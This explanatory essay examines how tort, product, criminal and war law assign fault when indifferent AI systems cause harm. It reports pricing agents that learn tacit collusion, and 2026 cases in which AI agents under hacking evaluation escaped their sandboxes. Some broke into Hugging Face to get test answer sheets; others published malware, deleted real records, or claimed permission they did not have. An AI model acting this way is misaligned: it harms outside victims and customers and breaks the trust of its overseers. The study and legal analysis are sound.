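An indifferent company cares about that $5 million only if it expects to pay it. Suppose only a quarter of such harms lead to a judgment, because victims don't realize what hurt them, can't prove it or can't afford a lawyer. The company's expected liability is then $1.25 million, so it saves $750,000 on average by leaving out the safeguard, even though a court would call that negligent.

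Under the Hand formula, the company should act as if the ranker's weight on harm, *w*, were −1, so that a dollar of somebody else's loss counts the same as a dollar of its own. Perfectly enforced liability would make even a company with no concern for its victims behave that way. If only one harm in four leads to a judgment, such a company behaves as if *w* were −0.25.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998) that courts should correct for this by setting damages at the loss divided by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. Here that means multiplying damages by four, to $4 billion per judgment. Expected liability would return to $5 million, and the company would buy the safeguard. A multiplier of just over 1.6 would be enough to make the company buy this safeguard, but it would then refuse one costing $3 million, which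 is also worth buying.

Raising the multiplier adds no deterrence once the judgment exceeds what a company can pay. A start-up with $300 million can't pay a $4 billion judgment, so the most it can expect to lose is a quarter of 0.5 per cent of $300 million, or $375,000. It will leave the safeguard out unless the law also requires it to hold enough insurance. The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A multiplier of four makes punitive damages three times the compensation, which may be acceptable. But if only one harm in 20 led to a judgment, punitive damages would have to be 19 times the compensation, and a court would probably reduce them.

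American courts don't usually base punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer will escape liability. The older *Restatement (Second) of Torts* reserves them for outrageous conduct, shown by an evil motive or by "reckless indifference to the rights of others". So a man who punches someone in front of 50 witnesses may owe punitive damages although he had no chance of escaping, while a careless company owes none even if its victims never find out what hurt them. A reckless company can owe a great deal. Ford escaped conviction in Indiana, but a California jury had already awarded $125 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, an award the judge cut to $3.5 million.

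### Paying without fault

Under strict liability a defendant pays for the harm even if he took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. According to *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, nineteenth-century American judges increasingly preferred negligence because strict liability might have held back industry, and later courts confined strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities.

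A company will often buy the same safeguards under strict liability as under negligence. If a $2 million safeguard prevents a $5 million expected loss, a company that expects to pay for every harm it is liable for will buy it under either rule. If the safeguard costs $8 million, the company won't buy it under either rule, but the victims bear the loss under negligence and the company bears it under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to do less of the dangerous activity, and courts don't have to work out what a reasonable company would have spent.

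Economists usually defend strict liability on grounds like these, but *Just Strict Liability* offers a moral defence. People who do a task themselves can notice a stranger in their way and adjust, which dynamite can't do. The article argues that someone who hands a task to a thing incapable of care therefore wrongs the people it injures, even if using it was reasonable and low-risk, and it extends this to AI that replaces human judgment. If that is right, an indifferent system's owner can wrong people without being careless. The argument is less persuasive where the machine is safer than the person it replaces, since a cyclist might reasonably prefer an automated van that always brakes to a caring but tired driver.

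Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. In most American states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item left the factory different from its design. For a defective design, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative was available, a test that uses much of the Hand formula. The video feed works exactly as its designers planned, so its victims would have to challenge the design, for example by arguing that *w* should have been −1 instead of zero.

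*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Victims could then win without showing that the developer had been careless. Herbosch thinks existing American law needs refinements of this sort rather than replacement, and compares the difficulty of proving that an AI caused a harm with that of proving that a doctor's treatment did.

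The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether installed on a device or run over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim shows it is likely.

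A manufacturer can generally still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. That is a much narrower excuse than not having looked. In January the video company doesn't know that its feed is hurting teenagers, but its ignorance is no defence if an ordinary study would have revealed the harm.

The directive covers medically recognized psychological harm, so a teenager with an eating disorder could have a claim if a court found the ranking software defective. The grandmother who lost $5,000 to a cloned voice probably couldn't use it against the company that made the voice generator, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. If a defect does cause damage that the directive covers, the manufacturer owes the victim the same compensation even if it meant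 no harm and a hacker deliberately exploited the defect.

### Why punish intent more?

One reason the law grades harm by state of mind is desert, the idea that people who do worse things deserve worse punishment. The owner of an indifferent system deserves punishment in proportion to what he knew or avoided knowing, so a manager who was warned deserves some punishment and a careful one deserves none.

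Another reason is that intended harm is usually more likely to happen and easier to avoid. In the Hand formula, the fraudster's probability of causing harm (*P*) is high because he keeps trying until somebody pays. His burden of avoiding it (*B*) is zero or less because it takes work to defraud someone and none to leave her alone. His conduct therefore clearly fails the test. The owner of an indifferent system usually faces a real burden in preventing harm, and the risk to each person may be tiny. But he may expose 100 million people to that risk, so the total expected harm can be far greater than any one fraudster could cause.

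Deterrence is often given as a reason too, because someone who plans a harm can take the penalty into account. Companies plan more carefully than most criminals, so this applies at least as strongly to managers who know about a danger and compare the cost of a fix with the cost of lawsuits. But penalties that apply only to companies that knew about a danger can't deter a company that never looked for it, and they give companies a reason not to look. Liability for negligence or for defective products removes much of the advantage of not looking.

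Deliberate wrongdoers also tend to hide what they do, so the few who are caught need heavier penalties. A company running an indifferent system may hide nothing, yet its victims can be just as hard to identify, because an eating disorder has many possible causes and the company holds the data that might link the disorder to its feed. Deterrence depends on how often wrongdoers escape penalties, whatever the reason.

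So desert supports grading punishment by state of mind, but the economic case for larger penalties often applies to indifferent companies as well. The Code's sentencing rules favour keeping offenders out of prison if they didn't expect serious harm, and also if the circumstances are unlikely to recur. The owner of a harmful system may honestly say he didn't expect serious harm, but he can't say the circumstances are unlikely to recur while the system keeps running.

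### The law of war

The law of armed conflict has separate rules for intended and incidental harm to civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, forbids deliberately attacking civilians, whatever the military benefit. It allows an attack on a military target even if the attacker expects civilians to die, unless their deaths would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty but accepts both principles as customary law. The two rules closely match the distinction between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber in the doctrine of double effect.

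During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, whose Maven system helped US forces find targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

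If those officials are right, the attackers thought the building was something other than a school, so they didn't aim at children and may not have weighed the children's deaths either. The ban on attacking civilians depends on what the attackers meant to hit, and the proportionality rule depends on what harm they expected. An attack based on bad information can therefore destroy a school without breaking either rule.

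The treaty covers this with a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, which works much like a negligence standard. A state that breaches this duty violates the treaty, but the officer hasn't necessarily committed a crime. In the case of General Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, but not mere negligence, can be enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. An officer who approved the strike despite a credible warning that the building was a school would be in a much worse legal position than one who relied on an old map.

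## Whose state of mind counts when software causes the harm?

A tribunal can examine the state of mind of an officer who approves a strike. When software makes the decision, there may be no such person, and a rule that requires intent then applies to nobody. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that this could shield the use of AI from liability wherever liability depends on intention, as it does in parts of free speech law, copyright and criminal law.

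The gap helps people whose software learned the harmful behaviour by itself. They may have been negligent, but most serious crimes require more than negligence. Prosecutors can't easily treat them as accomplices either, because, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an accomplice has to help with somebody else's crime, and software can't commit one. The gap doesn't help the voice-cloning fraudster, because someone who commits a crime with a program is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool.

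Courts can sometimes consider the programmer's state of mind. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the going rate, to the benefit of B2C2, a trading firm. Quoine cancelled the trades, and to justify that it had to show that they were a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known it. Only programs had been involved, so Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer was thinking nine months earlier, when choosing the price to quote if the market data disappeared. Quoine lost because it couldn't prove that the programmer expected people to accept that price only by mistake. The court's approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. If a program learns its own prices, there may be no earlier decision about them for a court to examine.

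### Prices that nobody agreed on

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $1,000 a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns $1,700 that day, but its rival then matches the lower price and each earns $600 a day. Over a week, undercutting brings in $1,700 + 6 × $600, or $5,300, while keeping the high price brings in $7,000.

Two owners who agree to keep their prices high commit a crime under American federal law. The ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, so if each owner calculates alone that they should keep prices high and does so, they generally commit no crime. Economists call this tacit collusion. It used to be fairly hard to sustain, because people misread their rivals and lose patience.

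Software may be better at keeping prices high. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one eventually earns. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that programs competing repeatedly on price learned to charge more than competition would normally allow. They can do this without communicating, according to *Institutional AI* (2026), though how stable the high prices are depends on timing and on what each program can observe.

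Later experiments used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude, partly to avoid starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents running simulated firms chose how much of several goods to sell and divided up the market.

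These results come from laboratory experiments, most of which pitted identical or nearly identical agents against each other in very simple markets, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes. There is little public data on how such agents price real goods, so nobody knows yet how much customers are losing.

Fish and colleagues also found that apparently innocuous phrases in an agent's instructions had a large effect on its prices. A manager might therefore try ten versions of the instructions, keep the most profitable one, and end up with an agent that colludes, though he never wanted to collude and may not know that he is doing it. His customers pay the same prices they would have paid if he had secretly fixed them with his rival.

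### Judging the people behind the software

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts stop looking for intent in these cases and instead presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would require the people who design, maintain and deploy a program to act reasonably. Where a human is already held to a higher standard than reasonableness, as a trustee managing someone else's money is, they would apply that same standard when a program does the job. Under these rules, nobody could reduce their duties by replacing an employee with software.

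This makes a case about software easier to win than the same case about a person. They defend the difference by explaining why the law cares about people's actual states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that he understood he was putting people in fear. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech because they worry about ending up in court. That reason for leniency doesn't apply to software, which doesn't censor itself out of worry.

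Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a senator's crimes, and it invents several, with dates. If a newspaper had printed the list, the senator would have to prove that the newspaper knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A chatbot has neither state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a badly designed product, and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering answers and testing. They would still apply the ordinary rules for people to someone who posts the list online, but would also treat writing a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, true or not, as knowing or reckless falsehood.

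The weakness in this argument is that the people behind software can fear lawsuits. A developer who may have to defend every false sentence about a politician could make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't protect a malicious speaker just because an audience wants to listen. That reply works better for deliberate lies than for honest mistakes, which the newspaper rule allows partly so that readers hear more about public figures.

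Their approach also doesn't fully solve the petrol stations' case. A court could presume that each pricing program intended its high price, but that wouldn't establish an agreement between them. Legislators would have to create a new duty, such as a duty to test pricing software against copies of itself before using it. One possible model is a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance, which would have made people liable for certain breaches of securities law by their AI, without proof of their state of mind, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

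### Defining intention for software

Another group of researchers tries to define intention precisely enough to test for it in a program. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume an agent that chooses whatever it expects to be best by its own scoring rule. They then build up the definition in three steps:

1. An agent intends an action if it has a choice and no alternative has a higher expected score.
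2. It intends to affect an outcome if fixing that outcome in advance would make some alternative action at least as good. If it has several reasons and none is enough alone, the test uses the smallest set of outcomes that would have this effect when fixed together, and the agent intends to affect all of them.
3. It intends a particular result if it intends to affect the outcome and that result is the best one it considers possible.

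The ranker with the adjustable weight on harm is a convenient test. It ranks item B (12 minutes, 3 units of harm) above item A (10 minutes, no harm) whether it is indifferent (*w* = 0), which gives B a score of 12, or malicious (*w* = +1), which gives B a score of 15. The table shows how A would score if some of B's results were going to happen anyway.

| Fixed at B's level | Score for A, indifferent ranker | Score for A, malicious ranker |
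|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Minutes | 12 | 12 |
| Harm | 10 | 13 |
| Minutes and harm | 12 | 15 |

For the indifferent ranker, fixing the minutes is enough to make A as good as B, so it intends to affect only the minutes. The malicious ranker still prefers B if only the minutes or only the harm is fixed. It becomes willing to switch to A only when both are fixed, so it intends to affect both. These results agree with the removal test.

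Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a flaw in the third step. They imagine a video recommender that can show a viewer either what she likes or something addictive. Occasionally she falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender an even higher score. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends her to watch only when she is asleep, because that gives the highest score, even though it can't make her fall asleep. Ward and colleagues apply the test separately to each set of circumstances, so the recommender intends her to watch when its choice of video is the reason she watches, but not when she would have left the app running anyway.

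The result is less favourable to the indifferent ranker if item B keeps viewers watching by making them anxious. Suppose anxiety alone accounts for the extra two minutes. If the viewer were going to be anxious anyway, she would also watch A for 12 minutes, and B would have no advantage in the ranking. So her anxiety counts as an intended means, although *w* is still zero. If the anxiety later leads to an eating disorder, the disorder doesn't count as intended, because it adds no minutes.

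A lawyer for the teenagers might object that anxiety and the disorder are the same illness, and the definition can't settle whether they are. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this problem in their version of the trolley case, where the trolley stops because it hits a man on a side track. If the model treats hitting him and killing him as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends only to hit him. If it treats them as one event, that person intends to kill him. The two sides in a lawsuit would therefore argue about whether to model anxiety and the disorder as one event or two.

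### Side effects that are almost certain

Criminal law often treats a foreseen side effect much like an intended one. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, describes a man who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He would still plant it if the passengers were going to die anyway, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent, he doesn't intend their deaths. English courts can still convict him of murder on the basis of what lawyers call oblique intent, because he knows that the passengers are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

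Ashton proposes that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it estimates that the side effect is almost certain given either its action or the result it wants. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the bomb explodes and he gets his money.

By June, the video company has evidence that any particular viewer is very unlikely to develop an eating disorder, but that at least one viewer almost certainly will. Ashton's definition therefore gives different answers depending on whether "the harm" means one particular girl's illness or any viewer's. Legal answers about what counts as knowledge vary in much the same way.

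Oblique intent also depends on the software's estimate of what its actions will cause. A ranker with no health data makes no estimate about eating disorders, so it can't obliquely intend them. Ashton recognizes that some learning programs never explicitly predict the results of their actions, and that a program with a bad estimate might escape a finding of intent. A company could exploit this by keeping health data away from its ranker. Ayres and Balkin's approach is harder to evade, because a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have collected the data.

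Ashton's definition of direct intent has the opposite problem. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But Ashton accepts as evidence of aim that the agent had an alternative less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this means the tactical bomber directly intends every civilian death that he foresaw and could have made less likely by staying at home. Ashton acknowledges this risk, noting that a self-driving car that always chose the safest action might never leave the garage.

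### Testing a real system

Ward and colleagues also have a version of their test that works without access to the software's scoring rule. An investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. So it intended to get the user to say "banana", not just to name any fruit.

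Another trial shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject.

The test could be useful in price-fixing investigations. In a simulation where one petrol station's rival is guaranteed to keep charging the high price all week, whatever happens, undercutting would earn the station 7 × $1,700, or $11,900, instead of $7,000. If the station's software starts undercutting when given that guarantee, it had been keeping its own price high in order to keep its rival's high. The guarantee would make no difference to software that had never connected its price with its rival's next move. The test can therefore distinguish tacit collusion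 from a price that is high for some other reason, but it can't show that the stations had an agreement.

Ashton suggests treating the software's intention as evidence of its owner's state of mind, rather than automatically attributing it to the owner. An owner who could have checked what the program was doing would find it harder to claim ignorance, and courts already treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it in some cases. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, add that some conduct is wrongful only because of its purpose. For example, competition law often bans conduct meant to drive a rival out of business, and courts cannot enforce such a ban if they refuse to find purposes in software.

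A simpler proposal is to score how intentional a system's behaviour looks. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) would rate purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4 and average the ratings. They haven't tested the scale yet. Their hypothetical contract-drafting assistant scores about 3, which may be a good reason to supervise it closely. But the score measures how well a system pursues goals in general, so it wouldn't help a court decide whether the system meant to cheat someone.

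### Legal duties for AI agents

A more radical answer is to make the software itself subject to the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning agents that developers design to refuse illegal orders. But the law imposes duties on persons, so AI agents currently have no legal duties to break. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* illustrates this gap by comparing the proposal to telling cows to follow the law.

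One way to fill the gap is to treat an AI agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Courts could start doing this without deciding what an AI is. LawAI prefers the alternative, in which legislators give AI agents actual legal duties but not necessarily any rights.

LawAI mainly argues that comparing AI agents with humans will become strained. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing that. Giving AI agents real duties would also fit better with the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. That rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an AI agent without duties can't commit one.

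The petrol stations provide another argument for real duties. A person who kept his price high for fear of a price war would generally break no federal law, so software judged by the same standard would break none either. Only a duty written for software could forbid it from doing the same, because it does so more reliably than people. But a legislature could achieve much the same by putting the duty on the company that uses the software, and a company, unlike software, can pay a fine.

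### Reading fault from the objective

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) keep liability with people but use the software as evidence against them. Their framework uses what a system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as proxies for its makers' intent, foresight and care. For instance, if developers reward a program for bypassing copyright protection, the reward is direct evidence that they intended infringement.

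Their example of a weaker case is the target "maximize user engagement at all costs". They think this target may point to recklessness or negligence if it foreseeably leads to harmful or addictive content, but not to a specific intent to harm. This seems right about intent, since someone could write such a target without wanting to hurt anyone.

It is less clear whether the objective shows recklessness. The video company's feed has the same objective in January as in June, and an objective function doesn't record who was aware of which risks. The words "at all costs" in an objective would help a plaintiff, but an engineer is more likely to have written a formula for minutes watched. Almost every objective leaves out almost every possible harm, so giving a harm zero weight is weak evidence of recklessness on its own.

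A change in the objective can be much better evidence. Suppose the company's engineers tested a version of the feed with *w* at −1, found that it protected teenagers but reduced viewing by 2 per cent, and went back to zero. A court could conclude from the company's records, without deciding whether software has intentions, that the engineers knew of the harm, had a remedy and rejected it to preserve viewing time.

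Mukherjee and Chang also argue that if a system's logs show that it predicted a way of talking to users was likely to cause distress, the developer can't plausibly call the distress unforeseeable. They would go further and treat developers as knowing the risks described in the training data. This is harder to accept, because a language model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of nearly every known danger, so its developer would count as having foreseen nearly everything. Relying on logs also gives companies a reason to keep fewer of them, unless regulators require logging.

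### What if nobody could have known?

California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but a plaintiff still has to prove her claim. In a negligence case, she must show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. If her claim requires intent, she must find a person who had it.

Some philosophers think a machine's autonomy should sometimes excuse its maker. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker of a learning machine "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang). If he is right, an objective standard may punish companies for events they could not have foreseen, however careful they were.

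The best reply is that a standard of reasonable care applies to a company's precautions, which it can take without predicting exactly what will go wrong. A company that can't tell what its system will do knows that it can't, and it can test the system for longer, restrict what the system can reach, release it to fewer people or not release it. Ayres and Balkin count the decision to use AI at all among the choices that the law should regulate.

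They would also protect companies that take the right steps. In copyright cases, for example, a developer could keep its fair use defence if it filtered out answers that reproduce large parts of its training material, even though some copying would get through. Strict liability would not protect a careful developer, just as it does not protect a careful company that uses explosives.

The objection is stronger against presuming intent. Even if the presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, it can lead the law to treat a careless company as an intentional wrongdoer. That may be acceptable for awarding compensation, but not for imposing a prison sentence. What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, so developers can hardly claim now that such break-ins are unforeseeable.

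## What did the law make of AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026?

American prosecutors charge computer break-ins mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law that covers people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. In 2026, AI agents entered real companies' computers during tests of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack those companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the developers who ran the tests, and two senators have introduced a bill to make sure it does.

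### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had loosened their usual restrictions and put them in a sandbox whose only link to the outside was a piece of third-party software. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), the models found a flaw in that software on 9 July and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible.

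Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for their test. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that they reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but that Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets. This looks like indifferent optimization, because the test score was a proxy for hacking skill and the models would have scored just as well if the answers had been in the sandbox.

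Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents (*Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, Washington Examiner). President Trump had already signed an executive order on 2 June directing the Attorney General to prioritize Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. By 2 October, models from Meta and Google had also hacked outsiders, but *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), published that day, still discussed charges against AI companies as a hypothetical.

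### Anthropic's two accounts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Each test had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment.

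In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident and withdrew most of that judgment.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
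| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's system after its own target shut down | Decided that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records | Wrote that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise, and tried eight times to abandon the task |

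Anthropic now attributes the models' conduct to "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing) and "recklessness" (continuing the task even when this could cause harm). It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate independently.

The July post cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for optimism. For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed that run many times from the same moment. The model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original decision may have been luck.

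Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The company changed its mind within six weeks, even though it had the complete logs and the models themselves. A jury with less evidence and less expertise would find it harder to determine what a model believed.

### Did Mythos 5 know?

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so it matters whether the model had recognized that the internet might be real.

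Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then edited Mythos 5's input and reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. Adding clues that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the clues. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet, and not a replica, reduced uploads by the original route to zero. In 22 per cent of the replays with that statement, the model looked for a simulated way to upload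 the software instead.

That search for a simulated route is close to a real-life removal test. The model preferred the harmless version, so harm was not part of its goal. It also seems to have given harm some weight, since a completely indifferent system would have continued after reading the line. Or it may have been following a rule against attacking real systems, without weighing harm at all.

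In the replays, Mythos 5 behaved much like a hunter who sees something move in the bushes, says "that might be a person", and fires anyway. The hunter is reckless even though he would never shoot at someone he was sure was there.

The model's statements are less clearly expressions of belief than the hunter's. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered the figure to between 1 and 2 per cent. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Such answers from a human defendant would help a prosecutor. But Anthropic found that the model's answers changed with the wording of the question, and its analysis of the model's internal activity found only weak signs of unspoken doubt.

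Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder that only the listed systems were in scope, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. A person's concern for strangers doesn't normally change that quickly, so the model's behaviour looks more like momentum than a settled attitude to risk. It doesn't clearly fit any of the legal grades of fault.

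Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference to how often Opus 4.7 went ahead (67 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in unedited replays), but a notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time, but it always withdrew the claim when they asked who had given permission. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it had permission and almost never checked.

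### What did the company know?

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also caused severe harm only when they had written, correctly, that something about the setting was fake.

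These rates are better evidence of what a developer can find out than of what a model believes. Anthropic could have run such a test before releasing Mythos 5, and has since made it standard. The lower rates for the newer models also suggest that a safer design was possible, which victims of a defective product often have to show.

Anthropic's training records show that it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. That version had done slightly worse on safety tests, but the decline was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

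Anthropic's choice resembles the video company's decision to reject a safer feed because it reduced viewing. But the video company's engineers knew that their feed was harming teenagers, while Anthropic had only weak evidence of danger and some evidence that the exercises reduced the model's effort. On those facts, a court might find negligence but probably would not find recklessness. It would not need to determine what Mythos 5 believed to decide either question.

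### The Act, element by element

To win a civil claim under the main provision of the CFAA, a victim must prove each element in the table below, which follows the list in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. A "protected computer" is practically any computer connected to the internet.

| Element | Criminal who orders an agent to break in | OpenAI at Hugging Face |
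|---|---|---|
| Accessed a protected computer | Yes, using the agent | Arguably, since it ran the agents |
| Did so intentionally | Yes | No sign that anyone chose to |
| Had no authorization | Yes | Yes |
| Obtained information | Usually | Yes |
| Caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year | Usually | Probably, counting the cost of the response |

The main gap in the case against OpenAI is intent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that another provision, Section 1030(a)(5)(B), could fill it. It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

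The company may well have been reckless, but in this provision recklessness applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have intended to enter the computer. The next clause covers damage caused even without recklessness, but it also requires intentional access. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network on purpose and wipes its records by mistake is therefore guilty, whereas it is doubtful that the Act covers a company whose software breaks in without being told to.

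The Act also defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying files may not count. Deleting records, as Opus 4.7 did, does count. Anthropic could face more liability than OpenAI on damage alone, even though OpenAI knew its sandbox was connected to the outside and Anthropic thought its test machines were not.

Justice Department policy makes a prosecution harder because prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI took days to identify its models as the intruders. The delay suggests weak monitoring, but it would help OpenAI argue that it lacked this knowledge.

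### A worm and a shopping assistant

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that he hadn't meant to damage anything. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as it then stood, required intent to access the computers but not intent to damage them.

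Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support of liability because the program did its damage without further direction from its creator. But Morris wrote it to enter other people's computers and misjudged what would happen next, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to break into test machines. *Morris* would be a better precedent against a developer who released an agent to enter every computer it could find and hoped that none would crash.

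The other recent precedent is about who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent does the work. Perplexity, an AI company, has a browser assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before the browser's release that its AI products were not authorized to use the store. Amazon sued in November 2025 and in March 2026 won an order blocking the assistant.

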